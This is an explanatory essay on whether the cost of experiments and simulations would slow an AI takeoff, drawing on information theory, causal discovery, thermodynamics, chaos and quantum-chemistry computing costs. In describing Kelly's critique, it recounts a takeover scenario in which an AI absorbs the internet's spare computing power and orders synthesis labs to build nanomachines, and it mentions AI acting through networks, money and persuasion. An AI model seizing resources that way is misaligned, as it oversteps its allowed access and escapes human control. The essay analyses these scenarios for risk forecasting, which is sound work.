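# Would the cost of experiments and simulations slow an AI takeoff that depends on engineering matter?

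## The claim and the three questions inside it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity (Good 1966). Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good gave no duration for the explosion in that passage, but later writers did. Much of the debate over AI risk depends on how long a takeoff would last, because governments and laboratories would have time to react if it took thirty years but not if it took thirty hours.

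People use "fast" takeoff to mean anything from minutes to months, and days to months is a fair middle reading. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes two of the best-known descriptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 of a takeoff over "minutes, hours, or days". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2008 of self-improvement that "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate" and one of decades or centuries "slow". LessWrong's wiki entry *AI takeoff* calls the fast kind "hard" and includes months in it, so a three-month takeoff is hard by its definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

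The answer also depends on where the takeoff ends. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, measure it from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, but they allow another end point, a world in which AI systems do almost all economically productive work. An AI could in principle outthink everyone without anybody building a new kind of machine, but it could hardly take over farming, mining and surgery that way.

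In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a pen balanced on its tip. Once the pen tilts a little, gravity pulls it further, and smarter systems would likewise have an easier time making themselves smarter. Nothing in this comparison slows the process down. According to the argument about experiments, the need to run them would.

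### The argument in premises

1. A takeoff that transforms the world needs new physical technology, such as new materials, machines, medicines or weapons.
2. New physical technology needs facts that nobody yet knows.
3. Those facts come only from experiment, or from simulation accurate enough to stand in for experiment.
4. Experiments and accurate simulations cost energy, money, computing and waiting time, and greater intelligence does not remove those costs.
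5. So the costs slow the takeoff, however intelligent the AI is.

People who expect fast change often accept the opening premise. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing by machines that place atoms or molecules precisely) within "a year or two". Both are physical technologies that nobody has built.

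Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, uses drug discovery to illustrate how long experiments can take. Chemists estimate that there are around 10³³ potentially interesting drug-like molecules. Making a promising one takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. A laboratory can test many molecules at once, but discoveries build on earlier ones, so some of the work has to be done in sequence.

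The conclusion that the costs "slow the takeoff" doesn't say by how much. It is true whether the delay is an afternoon or a century, which is one reason the two sides fail to address each other's arguments.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made an early, blunt version of the argument in *Thinkism*, an essay published on his site The Technium on 29 September 2008. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in hours, works out how to design proteins in a few more hours, emails orders to synthesis laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a first nanoscale machine by courier. Kelly replied that nobody will cure ageing or build a fusion reactor by reading the existing literature. He argued that experiments on living things take days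 to years because cells have their own pace, and that without a collider even the cleverest physicist learns nothing new about subatomic particles. He thought simulation would not remove this limit, because people must check a simulation against the slow process it imitates. He accepted that a super AI would speed up science but did not estimate by how much, and his examples all come from slow fields.

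Others have made similar arguments. Sandberg (2018), writing on the limits of fast computing, noted that interaction with the physical world may be hard to speed up because large-scale actuators, the motors and moving parts through which a computer acts on things, respond slowly. The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* applied the objection to AI research itself. It argues that scientific and engineering projects take longer than hours or days, so the step from subhuman to superhuman AI would too. This inference is based on projects that humans ran at human speed, and the essay concedes that much faster minds might change it. By 2025 there was a related debate over whether a shortage of computing would slow AI research; Luuk cites a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu.

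The 2026 versions of the claim are narrower than Kelly's. Kelly told his readers that they could relax. Luuk applies the claim only to takeoffs that need substantial physical innovation, treating purely digital routes as an exception, and supports it with a simulation model in which every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Epoch AI complains that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop, and it does not side with the sceptics.

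### Samples and what they cost

This argument is mostly about quantities, and an example helps to keep them apart. Suppose an engineer needs an alloy for a turbine disc. It has to carry a given load at 700°C for 1,000 hours without stretching more than a set amount. She can mix five metals in steps of 5 per cent, which gives 10,626 possible recipes.

A *sample* is one informative result about a physical system. To get one, she melts the ingredients of a recipe, casts a bar, loads it in a furnace and measures how much it stretches. A simulation can also yield a sample, but only if it is accurate enough that she would accept its output in place of the measurement. If she would still have to check the result in the furnace, the simulation has given her a useful hint about where to look, but not a sample.

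The *sample cost* is everything she spends on one result: metal, electricity, wages and furnace time, or computing if she simulates, plus the wait. The wait, called *test latency*, is the time between starting a test and having its result. Here it is 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and it would be just as long if she could think a million times faster.

*Sample complexity* is the number of samples needed to reach a stated goal with a stated confidence. If one alloy recipe in a hundred meets the specification and a metallurgist picks recipes at random, she needs 299 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. A better metallurgist, who can narrow the list to recipes of which one in five works, needs 14 tests for the same chance. He has greater *sample efficiency* because he learns more from each result, including results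 that other people published years ago, and so needs fewer new ones.

Run one after another, 299 six-week tests take 34 years and 14 take 19 months. With a furnace for every bar, both jobs take six weeks and differ only in cost. So money can substitute for cleverness here, up to a point. Neither gets the job below six weeks unless somebody finds a shorter test that predicts the long one. Engineers already do this by running hotter, briefer tests and extrapolating, at some risk of being wrong. The furnaces can run side by side only if the engineer can list every test in advance. If each result decides what she tries next, she has to run the tests in sequence, through repeated rounds of proposing, making, measuring and revising that engineers call design-build-test cycles.

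### The case for a fast takeoff anyway

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the opposing case before Kelly's essay, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Animals adapt and invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variant by whether it lives or dies. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running them much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. The analogy shows that thought has replaced physical trials before, on a huge scale. It is a weaker guide to the next step, because natural selection is extraordinarily wasteful and human engineers have already cut most of that waste.

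A more direct reply is that a better reasoner needs less evidence. The metallurgist needed 14 tests rather than 299 purely because of knowledge and judgement, and the example doesn't show that 14 is the minimum. Luuk reports Bostrom's view that a superintelligence could guess a lot from little evidence, or even none. Luuk answers that a conjecture becomes knowledge only when somebody confirms it, and points to the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But physicists kept using the theory during those 48 years, and an AI trying to build a working device may not need the theory behind it to be confirmed.

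Tests can also get faster. Much of the time between an idea and a result is spent waiting for funding, a delivery, a free slot on the instrument, or the end of the weekend. An AI that runs an automated laboratory around the clock could remove a lot of this delay, though the 1,000 hours in the furnace would remain. It could also start with things that respond quickly, such as small ones, and leave turbine discs for later.

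The missing facts may already be in the scientific literature. No human has read more than a small fraction of it, and the answer may lie in two papers that nobody has considered together. Luuk lists this among the influential views that anyone making the bottleneck argument has to address. A takeoff may also need no new physical technology, if AI systems improve through better algorithms on existing computers and then act through networks, money and persuasion.

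These replies weaken the argument about experiments to different degrees. If existing knowledge is enough, or if the takeoff needs no new technology, the argument fails. If tests only become fewer and faster, the argument still holds but the delay is shorter, and someone has to estimate how much shorter. Many statements of the fast view say only what "could" happen and don't give that estimate.

### Three questions

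The claim contains three questions: does a limit exist, how large is it, and can a fast takeoff avoid it? People often confuse them, and most of the disagreement comes from answering one as though it were another.

Almost nobody denies that physical processes limit how fast an AI could act. Even in the scenario that Kelly attacked, the AI orders its proteins and then waits two days for the courier. Kelly disputed the length of the delay, expecting years or generations of experiments rather than two days.

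Whether a takeoff still counts as fast depends on how long testing delays it. If it needs two rounds of a 1,000-hour furnace test, testing adds about twelve weeks, and a takeoff of a few months remains possible. If it needs twenty rounds in sequence, testing adds two years and three months. Each round takes the same time in both cases, so proving that nobody can shorten the test would not show how many rounds a takeoff needs.

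Suppose Anna and Ben agree entirely about the furnace. Anna thinks an AI must have better chips, robots and power plants before it can outrun its makers. She counts at least twenty rounds of testing on the way, so she concludes that the takeoff will take years. Ben expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI through better algorithms alone, on a roughly fixed stock of computers. He counts no rounds of testing and concludes that the takeoff may take weeks. More measurements of alloys would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about the route to takeoff. Luuk defends the bottleneck but partly agrees with Ben, accepting that an AI can run its trials at the speed of computation in purely digital settings.

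### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical and physical bounds bear on whether a floor exists. A proof about the fewest samples that a task requires, or the least energy that a computation requires, holds for every possible mind. But the floor may be far below what anyone uses in practice. For example, a proof that the alloy search needs at least three tests would not hinder a metallurgist who planned to run fourteen.

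Evidence about size is messier. Measurements of how much computation accurate simulations need show how much experimentation computers can take over at present, but new algorithms can change the answer. Laboratory trials come closest to measuring sample efficiency, since researchers can give an AI and a conventional method the same task and count the tests each needs, but they cover only today's systems and tasks small enough to finish. The industrial record covers whole technologies, from discovery to product, but it mixes delays caused by physics with those caused by committees, and an AI might remove only one of the two. Historical cases and thought experiments can show that it is possible to learn a great deal from a few observations, but not how often it happens. Formal models turn assumptions about latency and efficiency into durations, which shows which assumption matters most, though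 the assumptions themselves need support from elsewhere.

The most relevant work on the route is exploratory engineering, which produces detailed designs for technologies that nobody can build yet, including molecular nanotechnology. Epoch AI defends the method with two successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they were used. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases to make its point. Tsiolkovsky's case also shows the limit of a design study, because he was right about the physics and building the rocket still took four decades. Humans did that work on human budgets, so the delay doesn't show how long an AI would have needed.

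Epoch AI instead wants someone to pick a technology, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control, and then estimate how long the technology would take to develop. It could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build and that could double in size within weeks. The more common substitutes are weaker. Gross domestic product can grow tenfold without showing when any particular technology will arrive, and a fruit fly population that doubles in days shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that an AI's factories would. Where nobody has made such an estimate, only forecasts remain, and a forecast about the route is only as good as the forecaster's reading of all the other evidence.

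## What information theory and thermodynamics require

A lower bound slows an AI only if the AI would otherwise use less, so it matters how far each bound lies below what a good designer would use anyway.

### Counting

Suppose exactly one item in a list of N is the right one, and each item is equally likely to be it. A yes-or-no test can at best split the list in half and rule out one half, so finding the right item takes at least log₂ N tests. Information theorists count in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one item from N therefore takes log₂ N bits, which is ten bits for a list of 1,024.

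A search might have 10⁶⁰ candidate molecules, only one of which does the job. That is far more than the 10³³ in Luuk's example, and far more than anybody could ever make. If each yes-or-no test rules out half the remaining candidates, 200 tests are enough, because the base-2 logarithm of 10⁶⁰ is about 199. But if each test covers only one molecule, and a failure gives no information about the rest, the search takes about 5 × 10⁵⁹ tests on average. A billion laboratories, each testing a billion molecules a second, would need about 10²⁴ times the age of the universe.

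Both searches start from the same list, but their tests yield different amounts of information. A molecule picked blindly from 10⁶⁰ will almost certainly fail, so testing it yields almost no information, about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁸ bits on average. A test that rules out half the candidates yields one bit.

The size of the list matters much less. With Luuk's 10³³ molecules instead of 10⁶⁰, the halving search drops from 200 tests to 110, while testing molecules one by one is still hopeless, at 5 × 10³² tests. A chemist can therefore infer very little about how long the search must take from the size of the space unless she also knows what a single test can rule out.

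Real chemistry lies between the two extremes. No laboratory can test half of all molecules at once, but a chemist who works out why one molecule failed can often rule out many others. If one bulky group does not fit the target protein, for example, she can rule out every other molecule with the same group in the same place. A measurement with 1,000 distinguishable values can also provide almost ten bits of information, while a yes-or-no result provides at most one. Usually more than one molecule would work, which reduces the information needed. If one in a million works, the search needs only about 20 bits, though blind testing would still take a million tries on average.

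The 199 bits hardly limit a takeoff. They fit into 25 bytes, less than a short text message, and some may already be in published papers. Getting them need not take long either, if the searcher can list all 200 tests in advance and run them in parallel.

The bound does rule out designing something from no evidence. If existing knowledge leaves 20 bits undetermined, a designer must get them from new evidence or guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Bostrom's superintelligence, which infers a lot from little evidence, can do so only where earlier evidence has narrowed the possibilities.

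### Noise

Two turbine bars made from the same recipe never stretch by exactly the same amount. If n measurements have independent errors of typical size σ, their average has a typical error of σ/√n, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many measurements. If single bars scatter by 10 per cent, 100 bars give the average to about 1 per cent, and getting to 0.1 per cent takes 10,000. Statisticians have proved that when the errors follow a bell curve, no unbiased method of analysis can do better with the same data, so even a cleverer analyst would need more data or other information to reduce the error.

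Designers often need to make a decision rather than know a precise number, though, and that takes fewer tests. Suppose the engineer only wants to know whether an alloy is good or bad, and the two possibilities differ by one standard deviation of the measurements on single bars. She will be wrong about 2.3 per cent of the time if she tests 16 bars, and about once in 30,000 times if she tests 64.

The bound matters most when the effect is small and each sample is expensive. If a drug cuts deaths from 10 per cent of patients to 9 per cent, for example, the standard formula shows that a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each of its two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance. An AI analysing the results could not cut that number by much. But if it had found a drug that cut deaths to 5 per cent, the trial would need only about 430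 patients in each group. Intelligence can reduce the number of samples needed by finding a bigger effect to measure, and better instruments or a redesigned test can reduce it further.

Repeated tests can also run in parallel, but repetition doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share. For example, if ten thousand bars are tested in furnaces whose thermometers all have the same fault, the result will be very precise but wrong.

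### Cause and effect

Observational data alone cannot settle some causal questions, however much of it there is. Suppose that A and C vary together, but that the connection disappears among cases with the same value of B. A might cause B, which causes C; C might cause B, which causes A; or B might cause both. All three produce the same pattern of dependence and independence, so the pattern cannot show which is right. An experimenter has to change A and see whether C changes and, if it doesn't, change C and see whether A changes.

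Raye concludes in the blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data ever collected would have to leave the room and intervene. This slightly overstates the case, because those data include the results of many past experiments. Together with known physics and the order in which events happened, those results already establish the direction of causation in many cases, so the AI would need to intervene only to answer the questions they leave open.

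Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many interventions a system of N variables requires. In each experiment, the scientist sets some of the variables at random, so that nothing else influences them, and observes the rest.

The proof is based on pairs of variables. If the scientist randomises one variable and the other responds no matter what else she holds fixed, the first directly causes the second. If the second doesn't respond, either the two have no direct link or the second influences the first. So every pair needs a second test, in which she randomises either the second variable or neither. Randomising both in the same test reveals nothing about the link between them.

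One variable at a time, this takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case, and choosing each experiment in the light of earlier results does not lower that number. A scientist who can randomise any number of variables together can do much better. She randomises half of them, then half of each half, and so on, until every pair has been split at least once. A final experiment in which she only watches completes the job. That takes log₂ N + 1 experiments. If she can randomise at most k variables at once, with k below N/2, the number is (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k. For 1,024 variables the formulas give:

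| Variables she can randomise at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| up to 16 | 191 |
| up to 64 | 63 |
| up to 256 | 19 |
| any number | 11 |

None of the eleven experiments in the last row depends on the result of another, so with enough equipment she could run them all at once. No amount of thought can replace these experiments, but eleven of them would not delay a takeoff for long.

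Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, that nothing biases which cases get into the data, and that the system has no feedback loops, but living cells have many. They also assume that each experiment yields enough data to identify every dependence without error, so one "experiment" in their theorems may stand for thousands of noisy measurements. For a system of N variables with hidden factors, they conjecture that N experiments that each change one variable would suffice, or 2 log₂ N experiments that each change several at once. For 1,024 variables, that means 20 experiments of the second kind.

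Prior knowledge can lower these numbers. The task is also easier outside the worst case, in which every variable is linked to every other and the scientist picks her targets in the unluckiest order. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies typical cases, allowing for hidden factors and assuming that the scientist intervenes on single variables picked at random. In random networks where a fixed share of all pairs are linked, the expected share of links whose direction she fails to recover shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In sparse networks that share need not shrink, though it varies less from one network to the next as the networks grow. The result is encouraging for real cells, but it comes from networks generated by a formula, not from measurements of cells.

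### The energy price of a bit

Information also has a minimum price in energy. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. Its entropy falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that entropy rise by at least as much somewhere else, which normally means that the cell gives off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

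E ≥ kT ln 2 for each bit erased,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the figure given in *Dissipative Learning* (2026). Experiments agree with the principle. *Thermodynamically Optimal Regularization under Information-Geometric Constraints* (2026) cites a test by Bérut and colleagues in 2012. The 199 bits that identify one molecule in 10⁶⁰ would cost about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to erase, less than the energy of two photons of green light.

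The bound applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett later showed that a computer can in principle work reversibly, meaning that every step can be run backwards, and that such a computer has to give off heat only when it clears its memory.

Analysing data irreversibly also takes a minimum amount of energy. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, calculated this minimum for fitting a straight line through the origin, one of the simplest tasks in statistics. The computer takes in n pairs of numbers, keeps a single slope and erases the rest, so the minimum energy grows almost in proportion to n. For 1,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, it is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The researchers also found that cleaner data take less energy to fit, and that in some conditions more data are not worth the energy, because part of the prediction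 error comes from noise that no slope can remove. Hasegawa (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Classifiers*, derived a trade-off between error and energy for systems that sort inputs into classes.

### Prediction and useless memory

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, asked how much energy a physical system wastes by remembering the wrong things. They considered any system that a fluctuating signal pushes about while its surroundings stay at a constant temperature, such as a molecule in a cell. The system's state carries some information about the signal's present value, which they call its memory. Part of that information is also about the signal's next value, and they call this part its predictive power. Each time the signal changes, the work irretrievably lost is on average

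W = kT (memory − predictive power),

with information in natural units (one bit is ln 2 of these). So each bit of memory that doesn't help with prediction wastes kT ln 2, the same amount as Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Over a whole run, the total of this useless memory sets a lower bound on the energy lost. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, checked in simple models how close real losses come to the bound. When the signal changes very slowly, useless memory accounts for the whole loss.

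If anything, this result favours the better reasoner, since a memory that holds only what predicts the future wastes less energy. It sets no minimum on the number of experiments. Its proof also assumes that the system does not influence the signal, whereas experimenters deliberately influence what they study.

### Bits per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) draws on such results to propose two measures for AI, both in bits per joule.

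One is for learning, and they call it "thermodynamic epiplexity per joule". Let Z stand for the unknown facts about an environment and W for the agent's memory. The measure is the new information about Z that the memory holds after an episode, beyond what it held before, divided by the energy used:

I(W after; Z | W before) / E.

The other, "empowerment per joule", measures control. It divides the amount of information that an agent's actions can reliably pass to its later observations by the energy those actions use. A robot arm that can put a sample into any one of 1,024 wells without error has ten bits of control over where the sample ends up.

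The agent learns about the facts only through its data, so it can't gain more information about the facts than about the data. Gaining information about the data requires an increase in entropy, which limits the number of bits to (ΔS + Q/T)/(k ln 2), where Q is the heat given off and ΔS is the change in the memory's own entropy. If the agent reuses its memory, so that ΔS averages zero over a cycle, it can learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule of heat, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 300 K. For control, Takahashi and Hayashi suggest the same scale as a plausible benchmark but do not prove it.

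The derivation requires that the temperature stay constant, that the memory and the data change in turn, and that each change in the memory obey the standard statistical rule linking such changes to heat. Most importantly, the energy total must include the energy used to prepare blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi give a construction that shows why.

Suppose an agent receives a register of n memory cells, all set to 0 using someone else's energy. The unknown Z is a string of n bits. The agent flips each cell whose counterpart in Z is a 1, so the register then holds a copy of Z. Repeating the flips would restore the zeros, so the operation is reversible and erases nothing. If the agent works slowly enough, it can keep the heat released as close to zero as it likes. It can therefore learn all of Z using almost no energy, and there is no upper limit on the bits it learns per joule.

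An operation that releases almost no heat still needs a blank register, which takes energy to clear. It also needs a long time, because heat falls to zero only as the operation becomes infinitely slow. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule. Bits per second matter more for a takeoff in which the AI is short of time, because the energy bound doesn't include time.

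Takahashi and Hayashi illustrate how far present practice is from the limit by comparing two language models from the same family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The larger model can encode a test text in 2.98 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), against 3.44 for the smaller. Over a billion tokens it saves about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, and its training took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more. That is about 0.1 bits saved per extra joule, more than 10²¹ times below the limit. The precise figure depends on the length of the test text, which is arbitrary. A text ten times as long would give ten times the bits for the same training energy. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the number depends on conventions, but no reasonable text length would close a gap of 21 orders of magnitude. They attribute the diminishing returns of larger training runs to algorithms and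 engineering losses, not to thermodynamics.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that such measures don't separate useful information from the rest. In a toy example, one agent learns the single bit that determines which action keeps it alive, and another memorises a bit of irrelevant noise. Both store one bit and use the same energy, but only the first has learned anything that matters to it. The objection also applies to laboratories, where an instrument can fill a disk with data that contain none of the 20 bits a designer is missing.

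### The cost of one real measurement

High-performance liquid chromatography is a routine way to separate a mixture and measure what is in it. *Introducing the carbon footprint reduction index (CaFRI) as a software-supported tool* puts the instrument's power at 0.5 to 1.5 kilowatts. In a test of its own equipment, the manufacturer Agilent ran 24 samples in two hours, or one every five minutes. Together, these figures give 150,000 to 450,000 joules per measurement.

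Landauer's minimum for one bit is roughly 10²⁶ times smaller than the energy the measurement uses. Even if the measurement yielded a million useful bits, it would use about 10²⁰ times the minimum for those bits. Laboratory instruments could become 10¹⁸ times more efficient without reaching the thermodynamic limit.

The energy that experiments actually use isn't much of an obstacle either. At 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one run costs a cent or two, which is trivial next to the chemist's wages. In the turbine test, the energy goes into keeping a metal bar at 700°C for 1,000 hours, because the engineer wants to know what those conditions do to it. The energy needed doesn't depend on how many bits she learns from the result. So Landauer's bound is a real limit, but it can't be the basis of an argument for a slow takeoff.

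### Chaos and feedback

Chaos is a more serious limit, because it restricts what even a perfect theory can predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by δ₀, the forecast after time t is off by about δ₀e^λt, where λ is the rate at which the system magnifies errors. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, so it lasts for

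T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurements. If errors double every two days and a forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times her initial one, her forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends it to 40 days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 60. If she gets the extra precision by averaging noisy measurements, each thousandfold improvement requires a million times as many of them. Thinking faster doesn't extend the forecast, because her data don't contain the missing information.

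Neil Lawrence makes a version of this argument, in which the accumulation of uncertainty limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. The preprint *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) agrees that prediction has limits but questions whether humans are close to them. Its evidence is a forecasting tournament on political events, in which the best amateurs outdid professional analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Some people can therefore get much more out of roughly the same information than others, which suggests that the typical forecaster is well short of the limit. The tournament doesn't show how much the best forecasters could be improved on, and political questions are very different from questions about turbine discs.

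Engineers have a better reply, which is that they mostly avoid having to make such forecasts. They choose designs whose behaviour they can predict. A clockmaker uses a pendulum that swings regularly, although a pendulum with a second one hanging from it can move chaotically. When engineers can't avoid chaos, as with the turbulent air around a wing, they usually need only an average such as the drag, and an average can be steady while the individual eddies are unpredictable. (Calculating it may still take a great deal of computing.)

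They also correct errors as they arise. Someone balancing a broom on her palm watches it and moves her hand, without predicting its motion a minute ahead. If an error doubles every second, a controller that corrects it ten times a second lets it grow by only about 7 per cent between corrections. The controller loses one bit of precision each second and has to regain at least one bit by measuring, which any cheap sensor can supply. The machine then does much of its measuring while it works, so the designer doesn't need to foresee every disturbance.

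Chaos therefore limits an AI that has to forecast the weather or a war much more than one that designs machines. But feedback works only if somebody can detect an error and correct it before it grows too large. A flight computer can adjust a wing flap many times a second, but a doctor can't take back a drug that patients swallowed ten years ago. If she can't predict the drug's late effects, she has to wait for them to appear.

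## The computing cost of accurate simulation

Chaos limits prediction even with unlimited computing, but for most questions about molecules and materials, a lack of computing limits it first. Physicists have known Schrödinger's equation, which governs them, since 1926, and an AI can look it up. If an AI could also solve it accurately and with little computing for any arrangement of atoms, a computer could supply many of the samples that now come from a laboratory.

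### The many-electron problem

Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wavefunction, which has a value at every point in space. A programmer can store it approximately by recording its value at each of the 1,000 points of a grid with ten points in each direction. Electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the other is. For two electrons, the programmer therefore has to record a value for every pair of points, a million in all. For N electrons, it takes 1,000ᴺ values.

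One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing their wavefunction on this coarse grid takes 10⁸⁴ values, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A million times more memory would make room for only two more electrons. Because electrons are identical, the programmer can leave out duplicate values, but dividing by the 3 × 10²⁹ possible orderings of 28 electrons still leaves more than 10⁵⁴ values.

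Chemists usually want only a few numbers, though, such as the energy needed to break a bond, and they have found ways to approximate those numbers without storing the whole wavefunction.

### Cheaper methods

The most popular method is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which is the average amount of electron at each point and needs only 1,000 values on the same grid, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density alone determines the lowest possible energy. A formula that turns a density into an energy is called a functional. Nobody knows the exact form of its exchange-correlation part, which corrects for the way electrons avoid each other, so users have to choose from hundreds of approximations to it.

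*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the amount of computation DFT requires depends on the functional. With the simpler functionals, it grows as N³. "Hybrid" functionals, which add information about individual electrons' wavefunctions, are usually more accurate, but the computation grows as N⁴, or as N⁵ or faster for the more elaborate kinds.

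The GW method usually starts from a DFT result and calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, accounting for how the other electrons rearrange in response. Coupled-cluster methods start from an approximation in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, then add corrections for pairs and triples of electrons that move together. Chemists treat them as the standard for accuracy on small molecules.

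| Method | Growth in cost | Cost of ten times as many electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple DFT | N³ | 1,000 times |
| Hybrid DFT | N⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Conventional GW | N⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Standard coupled cluster | N⁷ | 10 million times |

The usual target, "chemical accuracy", is an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). This is demanding because reaction speeds depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five.

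### A band gap, scaled up

The band gap of a crystal is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, so a designer of either would like to calculate it. Suppose a 128-core computer takes one minute to do so for 100 electrons with the simplest kind of DFT. If GW costs N⁴ where DFT costs N³, it takes 100 times as long for the same crystal, and the gap widens with size:

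| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

So a calculation's computing time can grow far more slowly than exponentially and still exceed recorded history. The example assumes that the same constant, or prefactor, multiplies N³ and N⁴. Luise and colleagues point out that in practice these constants can differ by orders of magnitude between methods.

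The exponent also depends on the method. Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticGW-GPU*, ran GW on clusters of silicon and hydrogen with up to 35,144 electrons, and got each energy level in minutes on about 1,000 graphics processors. Extending the table to that size gives 2.9 million years for the conventional method on the imaginary computer. Their hardware was much faster, but even on a machine 100,000 times faster than the imaginary one, the conventional method would have needed 29 years. An earlier calculation that they cite, which is closer to the example, covered 10,976 electrons in under 2,000 core-hours, or about 16 hours on 128 cores.

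The improvement came from a better algorithm. Conventional GW adds up contributions from every pair of occupied and empty electron states. Thomas and colleagues instead average over random mixtures of those states. The number of mixtures they need doesn't grow with the size of the system, so the amount of computation grows only slightly faster than N. Other groups have reduced the exponent to about 3 without random sampling, and to 2.4 by using random mixtures in a different way. Human researchers found these methods, and an AI that is better at mathematics could presumably find more.

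Random sampling, however, introduces statistical error. Thomas and colleagues' error was under 0.03 electronvolts (eV), and cutting it to a tenth would take about 100 times as many samples, just as it would with noisy measurements. They also calculated one energy level at a time, for a well-behaved material.

A fast calculation can still be wrong. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared calculated band gaps with measured ones. Across the 94 materials with results from every method, the average error was 0.58 and 0.82 eV for two of the best DFT functionals, about 0.5 eV for a version of GW that takes less compute, and 0.30 eV for the most elaborate version of GW. An error of 0.30 eV is enough to turn a green LED blue. None of these methods is reliable enough for work that needs every band gap to within 1 per cent.

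Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments. Großmann and colleagues found their best calculations accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements, so for some simple crystals a simulation can already replace a laboratory measurement, and may be more accurate. But they could run the most elaborate calculations only on crystals whose repeating unit has at most six atoms, and even then got results for only 101 of 171. The whole study used several million processor-hours.

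### What the hardness proofs rule out

Even a very clever AI is very unlikely to find a form of DFT that is both exact and fast. In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007), Schuch and Verstraete proved that an efficient way to compute the exact functional, even approximately, would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in a class called QMA. These are the problems whose answers a quantum computer can check quickly. QMA includes NP, the class of problems whose answers an ordinary computer can check quickly, and almost every expert believes that some NP problems have no fast general solution.

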